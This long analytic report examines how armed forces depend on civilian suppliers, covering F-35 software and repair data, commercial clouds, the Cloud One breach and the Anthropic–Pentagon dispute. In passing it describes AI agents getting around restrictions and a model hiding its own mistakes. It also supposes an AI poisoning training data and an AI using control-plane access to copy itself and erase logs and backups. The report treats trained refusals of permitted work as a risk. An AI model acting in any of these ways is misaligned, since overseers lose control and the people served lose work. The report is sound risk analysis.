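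In fiscal 2025 the testers filed 17 fault reports against that release, six of them in the most severe category. Many of the faults were in functions that had worked in earlier versions, which DOT&E took as a sign that developers were not checking old functions properly after adding new ones. If a coding tool broke something by accident, the same testers would have a good chance of noticing.

A deliberately hidden fault would be harder to find. It might do nothing until a jet reached a certain place or date, and test flights cover only a small share of possible situations. Cybersecurity tests look for such weaknesses, but the F-35's testers completed only three of the nine planned for fiscal 2025, mainly because their team had lost staff. They could use only permanently grounded aircraft, which limited what they could try.

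These checks may also become faster and less thorough. The F-35 Joint Program Office's *Alis/Odin Autonomic Logistics Information System / Operational Data Integrated Network* says ODIN will let engineers develop and release updates quickly. Approving new weapons for the F-35 normally takes months or years, but it went much faster during the war with Iran, and one general hoped the faster process would become a model. Quick updates let a force fix a dangerous flaw sooner, but they also leave less time to find a flaw that a tool has introduced.

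An AI assistant that writes F-35 software for Lockheed Martin counts as a military AI. The same assistant counts as a civilian AI when it works on a CrowdStrike product for airlines and hospitals, but losing control of it there could still affect armed forces through their own computers or their suppliers'.

### The right to repair

A force could last longer without a contractor if its own mechanics could do more of the repairs. They would need technical data, such as drawings and repair procedures, and the legal right to use it. Buying an aircraft does not automatically give the buyer either.

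GAO has warned about the F-35's missing data since 2014. In 2023 program officials said that the cost of the data and slow negotiations with suppliers had kept many planned maintenance projects from starting. In 2025 GAO found that mechanics lacked the data to repair significant corrosion without contractors. A program official said that the government might have broad rights to a weapon's data while the depots that do major repairs still lacked the right to use the details they needed.

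Supporters of a "right to repair" want contractors to provide this information on fair terms. In April 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Army to seek this right in its contracts, and in July senators Elizabeth Warren and Tim Sheehy introduced a bill that would have applied to all the armed forces. Contractors objected that it would force them to give up trade secrets they had paid to develop and would discourage companies from working for the Pentagon. Both chambers put repair provisions in their drafts of the annual defence bill, but negotiators dropped them from the final text in December 2025.

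The contractors' objection has some merit, since a company that expects to lose its designs may charge more or decline to bid. The objection is weaker for information that a mechanic needs in a war zone, where the company's own staff may be unable to go. GAO has suggested a narrower remedy: Congress would clarify how to treat manufacturing details needed to operate and maintain a weapon.

Repair data would protect a force better against withholding than against corruption, because a mechanic with a full set of drawings could still rely on a false record when fitting a part. The contractor would also still control the jet's software unless the government obtained the source code and had people who understood it. In 2025 GAO also recommended that the Pentagon assess whether mechanics on deployment have the data and authority they need. The Pentagon agreed, but as of February 2026 it did not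 expect to finish this work until 2029, according to GAO.

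## Commercial cloud computing used by armed forces

The brigade bound for Poland keeps its load plan on a commercial cloud, and the F-35's new logistics software is built for the cloud. A cloud is a network of data centres whose owner rents out storage, processing power and ready-made programs. It usually protects data from ordinary faults better than a single server at the base would. But the customer does not control the machines, so it depends on the provider's staff and software to keep the data available.

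### What a force rents

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, groups its data centres into regions. Each region has several availability zones with separate buildings, power, cooling and network connections. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the design lets a region survive the loss of one zone but not a coordinated attack on several.

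An armed force can rent space in the same cloud regions as other customers, or pay for more separation. The Pentagon grades cloud services by Impact Level, a scale based on the sensitivity of the data they handle.

| What the force rents | Who else uses it | How users connect | Typical data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared region | Any paying customer | Internet | Public information (Level 2) |
| Government-only region | Public bodies and approved contractors | Internet or private lines, through monitored gateways | Sensitive but unclassified (Levels 4 and 5) |
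| Classified region | Agencies with the right clearance | Closed government networks | Secret (Level 6) or top secret |
| Field equipment | Usually one unit | Local network, with a link to the main cloud when there is one | Copies of what the unit needs |

Field equipment ranges from computers a soldier can carry to modular data centres, according to MeriTalk's *DISA Rebrands JWCC Next as Unified Cloud Marketplace*. This equipment can keep working when the link to the main cloud is slow or broken.

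Separate buildings protect a force from a strike on a public data centre, and a closed network keeps out most intruders. Neither protects against a fault in the provider's software, because a cloud company tends to install much the same programs in all its regions.

### The Pentagon's contracts and what runs on them

The Pentagon's department-wide cloud contract is the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC). In 2022 the Pentagon awarded it to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which compete for orders worth up to $9 billion in total. By June 2026 the Pentagon had placed 205 orders with a lifetime value of just over $7.2 billion, according to MeriTalk's *DISA’s Marshall Says Unified Cloud Marketplace Will Expand DOD Cloud Access*.

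In September 2026 the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which manages the contract, invited bids for a larger, ten-year replacement with a ceiling of $21.6 billion (Edwards, 2026, *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ*). The new contract covers data from unclassified to top secret. Only large cloud companies based in the United States may bid, but separate contracts will admit smaller providers. DISA expects to award the replacement between July and September 2027.

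The best public account of what the military runs on these clouds is about Cloud One, an Air Force platform that combines services from the same four companies. It had about 1,300 customers (military offices and programmes), according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DOD Canceled the Air Force’s $1.4B ‘Cloud One’ Contract*. Its managers counted 100 applications in 2023, according to their FedScoop article *Cloud One*.

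Some of these applications are close to combat. One combines air defence radar and other data from across North America. Another tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 Air Force locations, according to Stone and Satter (2026), in *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*. Others handle pay, maintenance and the medical records of military dogs. The applications must differ greatly in how long they can be unavailable before causing harm, since a dog's vaccination record can wait for weeks, while air defence controllers who lose their radar picture may need another source within minutes.

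Cloud One also hosts Platform One, a set of tools for writing software. According to Federal News Network's *DoD Cloud Exchange Keynote* (2021), teams working on the F-16, the F-35 and ground-based nuclear weapons systems had moved development work to it by 2021. An intruder in the cloud might therefore reach a weapon's software before anyone tests or signs it. The Air Force has not settled how much this matters. Air University's *Weapon System Vulnerabilities Introduced by Cloud Environments and Cyber Survivability* proposes research on how cloud dependence affects weapons.

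### Drone strikes on data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, after American and Israeli attacks on Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Another drone exploded near an Amazon data centre in Bahrain. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water from fire-suppression systems caused more damage. Two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE region went offline, along with one in Bahrain. Several large banks, payment companies and a ride-hailing service reported disruption.

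In April a second zone in Bahrain failed, and the whole region became unavailable. In September Amazon said it had exhausted every option for restoring what customers had left there, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. It also could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of the UAE zones. Markovic (2026) described the loss as permanent in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*. Amazon promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, almost a year after the first strikes.

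Most of the Bahrain customers avoided the worst losses because Amazon had advised them in March to move, and they did so before the second zone failed. A customer with a recent copy of its data in another region could resume work there, but backup power or waiting would not have restored the data of a customer without a copy. For cloud services, the second premise, that buffers run out before service returns, therefore depends on where the copies are as well as on how long repairs take.

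Iran said it had meant to hit the data centres. TechRadar's *Iran state media claims strikes on AWS data centers were deliberate* reports that Iran's Fars News Agency wrote that the purpose was to identify their role "in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities", though TechRadar could not verify the post. Tom's Hardware reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they chose the Bahrain site because Amazon hosted US military work there. Amazon declined to comment.

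No public evidence shows that the strikes interrupted any US military work. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, said that government data at Impact Levels 4 and 5 stays in facilities inside the United States, although the strikes might have affected contractors' data and non-operational data. ExecutiveBiz's *AWS Lands $581M Air Force Contract for Cloud One Support* reports that Amazon's Cloud One contract is worth $581.3 million and specifies facilities in the contiguous United States, which supports his claim about location.

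The military and banks use the same cloud companies, but often not the same buildings, so Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, overstates the overlap when he writes that the boundary between commercial clouds and military operations has largely vanished. He is more convincing when he says that nobody outside knows whether the strikes affected military computing, since the Pentagon would have good reason not to tell Iran if they had.

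In July Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain hub with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Even if the claim is true, the military effect was probably small, because the region had been offline since April.

### Outages at Amazon and Starlink

A cloud region can also fail without an attack. On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's northern Virginia region disrupted banks, messaging apps and many other services. Amazon attributed the outage to the automated programs that maintain the address records of one of its databases. One program, running late, installed an outdated set of addresses. Another then deleted that set because it was old, which left the database with no address.

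The automation could not repair the empty record, so engineers restored it by hand in under three hours. Other Amazon services that relied on the database took until the afternoon to recover. Amazon then switched off the automation worldwide while it corrected the flaw.

The programs involved were conventional automation, and people corrected them the same day, so this was a malfunction, not a loss of control. There is no public evidence that it stopped a US military mission. But the decision to switch the program off worldwide suggests that the same flaw existed in many regions, however far apart they were. It also shows that engineers could still do the program's job themselves.

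An outage of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, had clearer military effects in Ukraine. Soldiers in the field often need Starlink to reach a cloud. On the night of 24 July 2025 it failed worldwide for about two and a half hours, which SpaceX attributed to a fault in its internal software. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, said the service was down along the entire front. Units flew missions without a video feed and used strike drones for reconnaissance.

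The outage partly disabled these units, which kept fighting but saw less. Oleksandr Dmitriev, whose company OCHI combines video from thousands of Ukrainian drone crews, said that relying on cloud services to command units was a huge risk and that he wanted more local communications. Live video has almost no buffer, because an hour-old picture cannot guide a drone. Even a fault that engineers fix within hours can therefore satisfy the second premise for a mission that depends on live video.

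### Microsoft's decision on an Israeli unit

On 25 September 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some services, including cloud storage and AI services, for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. This is a clear example of a supplier withholding services, because there was no technical fault.

The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call had reported in August that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft data centres in Europe. Smith said that Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of the report and that it did not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft had examined its own business records, not the customer's data. It did not cut off the whole Israeli military, and its cybersecurity work for Israel continued.

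The effect on the unit appears to have been small. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out within days of the August article and planned to transfer it to Amazon. An Israeli security official said Microsoft's decision did not damage the army's operational capabilities. The official had reason to play down any harm, but the unit had about seven weeks between the article and Microsoft's announcement to make other arrangements. It could not count on as much time if a provider cut it off during a war.

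Microsoft could disable the services remotely, without the customer's consent. An AI system with the same permissions, or an intruder who had stolen them, could do the same, and the customer might have no warning.

### The breach of Cloud One

On 27 November 2026, Stone and Satter reported for Reuters that hackers had broken into Cloud One. Workers had discovered the intrusion about a month earlier, while upgrading the platform. An unnamed source said the hackers had used a software flaw to reach the control plane, the administrative layer used to manage a cloud's applications, accounts and machines. Reuters could not establish who the hackers were or whether they had taken any data.

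A day later the Associated Press published a calmer account, *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026). An unnamed person told the AP that the breach was a "minor nuisance" that affected no mission-critical or classified system, and that the Pentagon's cyber defenders had dealt with the threat. The Air Force would not discuss the state of its systems.

The two accounts are compatible. Hackers may reach a control plane without affecting the important applications, either because they do not know what they have found or because other defences stop them. But each central claim relies on one anonymous person, so it is not well established how far the hackers got or whether the important applications were unaffected.

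The Associated Press dates the Cloud One break-in to early 2026. If that is right, it went unnoticed for seven to ten months, about as long as Volt Typhoon's intrusion at the small Massachusetts utility. Nicolas Chaillan, the Air Force's chief software officer until 2021, said it should have been detected within minutes, according to DefenseScoop's *Cyber experts call for accountability following Cloud One breach* (2026). Chaillan has long criticised the Air Force for not following his security plans, but seven to ten months would be too long even by a much more lenient standard.

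The best-documented harm came after the discovery, when some users lost their administrator rights and plans to move more office applications to the platform stopped. Staff could not install updates on applications already running there, just as software companies were disclosing a new batch of serious flaws. The applications apparently kept running, but they became easier to attack with each week they went without updates.

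The hackers may have changed data or programs, but there is no public evidence that they did. The hack is also not known to have involved a loss of human control over AI. Chaillan and Taylar Rajic, a fellow at the think tank CSIS, both thought the hackers probably did not need AI.

### Why the control plane matters

An intruder who steals the password of a clerk who uses the munitions-tracking application can change whatever the clerk can, perhaps the recorded number of missiles at one base. The application records the change under the clerk's name, and someone at the base can check the number by counting the missiles.

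An intruder with full rights in the control plane would not need the clerk's password. They could copy the disk holding the entire database, change figures in it directly or replace the application with an altered version, and then do the same to other applications. They could also create new administrator accounts, which would let them return after the Air Force had fixed the original flaw.

The control plane often also manages backups and security logs. Maersk recovered because one copy of its user directory had been offline, but an intruder who can delete every connected copy may leave nothing to restore from. Cloud One hosts a database of security records that Air Force teams search for signs of hackers. If an intruder could alter those records, investigators would have trouble working out what else had changed.

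A break-in may give an intruder only some of these powers. A well-designed cloud limits each administrator's rights, keeps encryption keys and copies of the logs elsewhere, and requires a second person to approve large deletions. Rajic said that access to the control plane makes the applications inside "really easy" to reach, whereas the Reuters source said only that the hackers could in theory have checked the status of aircraft or the movement of spare parts. The Air Force has not described the safeguards that would show which account is closer to the truth.

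An intruder can cause a long disruption without changing anything, because the owner still has to prove that the system is intact. If Cloud One still has about 100 applications, and each takes a team two weeks to check, ten teams would need 20 weeks. In the meantime, the Air Force would have to decide which applications to trust. This affects the fourth premise, since people may shut the intruder out well before they can safely rely on the service again.

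An AI system outside human control could also use administrator access to a control plane to start new machines within minutes and run copies of itself on them at the military's expense. Engineers would have to find all of those machines to remove the AI.

### Whether four providers are safer than one

Military officials often present the cloud and the use of several providers as protection against failure. In 2019 an Air Force spokesman said moving to the cloud made the Air Force "less impacted by points of failure", according to Fox News' *Air Force cloud migration fights AI-enabled cyberattacks*. When the Department of the Navy placed orders with all four JWCC companies in June 2026, it listed fewer "single point dependencies" among the benefits.

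Whether this is true depends on how the force uses the four companies. If each has a 1 per cent chance of a serious outage on a given day, and their outages are independent, an application that runs on only one of them still has a 1 per cent chance of stopping that day, because the other three do not run it.

Spreading applications across providers can make a mission more vulnerable to outages. If loading an aircraft requires munitions records on one cloud and maintenance records on another, an outage at either stops the work. The chance of that is about 2 per cent, and the chance that at least one of the four companies is down is nearly 4 per cent. But the force is very unlikely to lose all its applications at once.

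The large gain comes from running the same application on two providers, because both would have to fail together, which on these assumptions happens on 0.01 per cent of days. But if both copies depend on one administrative layer that fails on 0.5 per cent of days, the application fails on about 0.51 per cent of days. Adding a third or fourth provider would barely reduce that figure, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared layer.

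Cloud One has a shared layer across its four clouds, which its designers intended to keep users from noticing which company's machines they were on. Chaillan promoted a single sign-on so that people could log in once instead of entering passwords repeatedly. This saves time and lets defenders apply one security rule everywhere. But an intruder who gets into the shared layer may reach applications on all four clouds, while one who gets into Amazon's cloud alone would reach only Amazon's part.

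Rajic told DefenseScoop that the risks of relying on outside companies "cascade" when there are several of them. A flaw at any one could let an intruder in. This is not a reason to use a single company, though, because a force with one provider has no alternative if that provider withholds its service, whereas Unit 8200 could reportedly turn to Amazon.

Moving between cloud services is rarely quick. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in October 2025 that Cloud One's customers would need until summer 2026 to transfer to JWCC after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cancelled a contract. A programme manager said that some applications might need re-engineering to run on another provider's cloud. JWCC's successor requires companies to let customers move data and applications out in standard formats, which should shorten such moves. It also calls for centrally managed security policies and automatic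 account creation, so a poor design could reproduce Cloud One's shared layer on a larger scale.

Using several cloud providers would make a force much safer if it kept a working copy of its most urgent applications with a second company, under different administrators and passwords, and regularly practised switching to that copy. This could roughly double the running cost of each copied application, which is easier to justify for tracking aircraft in air defence than for keeping veterinary records.

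## Commercial AI models on military networks

A military can also get AI models from commercial suppliers, which sell much the same models to banks, ports and power companies. The best-documented case is Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, because a dispute over its military use has put many technical details on the court record.

A copy of Claude that sorts intelligence for the Pentagon may have the same fault from training as a copy that a shipping clerk uses. A failure in a military AI can therefore begin at the civilian company that trained the model.

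### What military and civilian copies share

Training a language model produces an enormous set of numbers, called weights, which determine how it responds. Engineers can copy the weights to any sufficiently powerful computers, and each copy runs independently of the others. A power cut that stops one copy doesn't stop the rest, but every copy has the same faults in its weights.

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security work, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic trained both the commercial and government models, but the arrangements for running them differed.

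| | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov at the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Who puts it into service | Anthropic or a cloud company | The Pentagon or its contractors |
| Monitoring | Can detect harmful use and sometimes block it | Records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and blocks nothing |
| Usage rules | Anthropic's general policy | Fewer limits, but no lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans |
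| Checks on a new version | Anthropic's own | Tests by cloud companies and the Pentagon |

Anthropic could not see what Pentagon staff typed into Claude Gov, or alter or shut down a model after delivering it. An AI system that escaped control on the company's civilian servers would therefore have had no direct path to the Pentagon's copy.

An uncontrolled AI inside the developer could still have reached the Pentagon through training. For example, it could have altered the training data so that the next model underestimated loading times at one port. Commercial freight planners and the brigade's movement staff would both have received bad advice once they installed that version. The Pentagon tested new models with prompts that resembled real work, which would probably have exposed a common fault but could easily have missed one that depended on the name of a single port.

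Some government users have the same version of a model as commercial customers. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (unwire.hk, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Anthropic opened Claude Mythos 5.2, a cybersecurity model, to vetted public-sector teams on Amazon's government-only cloud. Approved customers can use it there on data covered by US arms-export rules. Organisations in an earlier trial reported at least 129,000 confirmed software flaws in four months, but Anthropic has not published how serious they were or how many were fixed.

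Through contractors' coding tools, Claude's mistakes could also reach a military network where Claude itself is forbidden.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a platform that gives military staff access to commercial models for unclassified work. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

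Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in emails to the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough to conduct lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. The company also said that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

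The Pentagon mainly objected to a company deciding which lawful operations its software may support. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic's leaders had proposed at a December meeting that the military call them for permission if it needed an exception. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), media reports in the court record identified the operation as the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. The California court found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop the use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it.

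On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use emergency law to force it to provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth also announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February.

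Hegseth made the designation formal in early March. Yet on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close". The California court thought this was hard to reconcile with Michael's description of Anthropic, two days earlier, as a hostile company and an unacceptable risk.

### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the apparent conflict between the rulings comes largely from a difference in wording.

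| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Failure to give notice first | Violated the Constitution | Harmless error |
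| Result | Designation invalid | Designation stands |

The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. But the D.C. Circuit found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that it was a "certainty" that Anthropic would manipulate how Claude worked, because the company deliberately trains it to refuse some tasks, though he accepted that it did so with "noble intentions". The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

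On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree to the request because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026), though three cases are little evidence for a forecast. The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

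### How long it took to replace Claude

The six-month period Hegseth set ended in late August. The Pentagon first said on 5 October, just over seven months after his order, that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, cites several people who said the military was still using Claude a week earlier, including in operations against Iran.

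Much of the difficulty came from Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, which the software company Palantir operates. Analysts use it to look through satellite images and drone footage. Maven passed data to Claude and other language models, which helped identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for commanders, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed such models were "not just plug and play". A former senior defence official recalled concern about moving from Anthropic to OpenAI and other suppliers.

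Michael gave reporters a more positive account in September, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). He said about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved and Maven had switched months earlier. He also said Maven's users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, faster than either. Michael was defending his own policy, and the BBC's sources were mostly anonymous. Both accounts could be broadly true if Maven had switched but other tools had not.

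Some of the new suppliers came through agreements the Pentagon made with other companies in May 2026 for its classified networks. It has signed contracts with Google, xAI and OpenAI during the dispute. ChatGPT and Grok have also joined GenAI.mil, where some staff still find the tools limited. One official told Vincent that they got as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. This is weak evidence about which model is better, because the official's main complaint was that GenAI.mil could not connect to an inbox or build agents (AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves). Access may vary between users, since the GenAI.mil task force was teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents in July.

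Civilian agencies removed Claude much faster. The government's personnel office blocked it immediately, and the Treasury removed it by the end of the following week. Switching a model off can take minutes, so most of the seven months must have gone into keeping the work going without it. A unit might have to reconnect its databases, rewrite its instructions for the new model and test the answers before analysts could rely on them.

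Claude can remain in products and services the Pentagon buys even after the Pentagon removes it from its own systems. Contractors have no general duty to stop using Anthropic's products unless a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq. The California order cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April, a month after the designation.

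The Pentagon chose to leave and Anthropic offered to help, so Anthropic did not withhold its service. The case is still good evidence about buffers. If a supplier had cut off the Pentagon without notice, and the military had held no copy of the model, some intelligence work might have been slower for months. Analysts could have gone back to reading the reports themselves, but no public estimate exists of how much they could have covered.

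### Who should set the limits

On CNBC in November, Michael said that a supplier whose terms ruled out weapons development or battle management was plainly a risk, because the Pentagon's supply chain consists of companies that do such work (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). The weapons example fits Anthropic poorly, since RedState reports that the company permitted weapons development, but his general argument does not depend on it. Elected governments, rather than companies, are accountable for military decisions. If a model refuses a task during an operation, soldiers could die while someone looks for a replacement.

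Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He writes that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of its product makes it uncertain whether an operation can go ahead. This argument does not depend on suspecting the supplier of sabotage.

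The case for suppliers' limits is that a developer knows how its model fails. Similarly, an aircraft maker can set a maximum load without claiming a veto over where the air force flies. Anthropic made this kind of argument about autonomous weapons. It bears directly on loss of control, because people have less time to correct a model that selects and attacks targets by itself. Anthropic's argument about surveillance was partly moral, which makes it harder to defend as engineering advice, although a supplier can still refuse to sell on moral grounds.

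OpenAI says that its Pentagon contracts set similar limits, forbidding mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The contracts may define these terms loosely. Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, but he runs a competitor, Anthropic. If OpenAI's limits are real, the Pentagon can evidently work with a supplier that limits how its models are used.

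How a limit works matters more to a commander than who wrote it. Anthropic's usage policy was a contract term that the company had no technical means of enforcing. If an officer had broken it, Claude Gov would have kept running, and any legal dispute would have come later. But a refusal that comes from training takes effect during the task, and the officer may not expect it. The D.C. Circuit gave weight to such refusals, including those at the public health agency.

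The Pentagon is right to worry about trained refusals, but replacing Anthropic does not remove them if other companies also train their models to refuse some requests. The Pentagon could reduce the danger by testing a model on the tasks of a planned operation and keeping an alternative ready. A company that had already questioned one operation could train more refusals into its next model, which is a reason to buy from someone else. Even the California court said the Pentagon was free to do that. The courts were deciding whether it could also bar the company from defence work. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the appeals court's reasoning might also let the government exclude other American suppliers whose restrictions get in its way.

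### When a developer pauses for safety

A developer may also stop its models for reasons unrelated to any military customer. In September 2026, after incidents in which its AI agents got around restrictions, OpenAI said it would pause most tool use by its most capable models. Tools let a model do more than write text, such as search a database or run a program. Without them, a model could still summarise a report that an analyst pasted in, but could not fetch the report itself.

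There is no public evidence that the pause took any service away from military users, or that OpenAI exempted them.

Whether such a pause could disable a force depends on who runs the model. If soldiers send their requests to the developer's servers, the developer can cut them off along with everyone else. The unit could then do only what it can manage by hand or with another model. If the force runs its own copy, as the Pentagon did with Claude Gov, the developer cannot switch it off. The force would miss new versions during the pause, but that is unlikely to matter much for a few weeks.

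But a pause doesn't make the military copy safe if it can't reach that copy. Suppose a developer finds that its newest model hides evidence of its own mistakes, and the developer turns off every copy it controls. The military copy has the same weights, so it probably hides its mistakes too, and it may have access to targeting data. Only the military can turn that copy off, and it may not know that it needs to. With Claude Gov, Anthropic could not see the prompts or the risk scores, so Pentagon staff would have had to notice the problem themselves or wait for a warning.

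A military might also be reluctant to act on a fault in its model. According to the BBC's sources, the military kept using Claude during a war although its own leaders had ordered the model's removal. A commander who relies on a model for intelligence could reasonably decide that losing it mid-campaign was more dangerous than a fault that had not yet caused harm. Running its own copy thus protects a force against having the model withheld, but makes the fourth premise, that people could not regain control in time, somewhat more likely to hold.

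A sensible contract would require the developer to tell the force at once why it had paused and which versions were affected. The force could then turn off the model's tools first, keep the model for reading and summarising, and have people check anything that might lead to a strike. Exempting military users from the pause without these precautions would leave a suspect model running where its errors could do the most damage.

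### More than one supplier

Michael said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, whatever the merits of the dispute with Anthropic. His main worry was that one supplier might fall behind its rivals. Having several suppliers also protects the military if one withholds its model, provided that staff have already tested another on the same task. A contract for a model that nobody has connected to Maven would not help much in the first week after a supplier withheld its own.

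A failure in Maven, like one in Cloud One's shared layer, could cut analysts off from every model they reach through it. Having four contracts would also offer little more protection than having one if a serious accident or a new law led several developers to pause at once.

Using several suppliers makes it harder for one company to disrupt military work, but it protects less against faults in the models themselves. Developers train their models in similar ways and on much of the same public text, so two models may make the same mistake. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings people cannot readily inspect. That concession helped Anthropic in court, but it also implies that the Pentagon cannot readily inspect Claude's replacements either.

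Suppose two models read the same 1,000 intelligence reports and each misreads 20. If their errors are independent, they should both misread fewer than one report on average, so an analyst who checks every disagreement will catch nearly all the errors. If half of each model's errors come from something both learned in training, they will both misread about ten reports. They may well agree on the wrong answer for those reports, and the analyst will probably trust it more because two models gave it.

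How often the Pentagon's models fail together is not public. The Pentagon could estimate this by testing all of them on the same reports, whose correct answers people have already checked, and counting the shared failures. If the models usually fail on the same reports, a human reader who starts from the original photograph or intercept would be a better check than another model.

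## Whether AI could take civilian services out of human control

Storms, drones, human hackers, company decisions and ordinary software faults have all interrupted services that armed forces use. AI adds a new cause only if an AI system has enough authority or access to stop or alter a service (the third premise) and people cannot regain control in time (the fourth). The AI could get that power from the operator or by breaking in from outside.

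### How much authority AI has now

In a grid control room, an AI that forecasts demand only supplies a number. If it predicts 900 megawatts for a hot afternoon and customers use 1,000, the staff see the gap and call on reserve power stations. An AI that recommends which lines to switch off has more influence, but a person still has to act on its advice. An AI that can open circuit breakers itself could black out a town before anyone had reviewed its decision.

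It is hard to tell from general accounts how many systems have reached the last of these stages. *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem*, an HSToday column by Mark Bailey of the National Intelligence University, makes one of the stronger claims, that utilities use AI to forecast demand, balance loads and decide how to route power across thousands of substations. But Bailey names no utility, so readers cannot check whether the software acts or only advises. He says only that AI could become part of air traffic management.

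*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Australia's national science agency, says that operators of critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they are learning to check it. In its hypothetical example from the power grid, an AI assistant reads manuals and incident reports for a transmission company, and someone tampers with a document it relies on. The assistant then recommends an unsafe switching action, which a tired operator accepts because it looks like normal procedure. The assistant had no authority to operate breakers, so the example suggests that human approval gives limited protection when the human is in a hurry.

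Managers may not know how much their staff already rely on AI. Thapa and colleagues describe "shadow AI", where staff use unapproved, unrecorded AI tools for tasks such as troubleshooting faults or writing code.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND essay (Jackson, 2026), cites a Deloitte survey in which almost a quarter of firms said they used AI agents at least moderately. Only one in five said they had a mature way of governing them. The survey covered firms that already use AI, so the share of all firms using agents is probably lower. It also doesn't show what the agents are allowed to do, and an agent that drafts invoices is much less dangerous than one that restarts servers.

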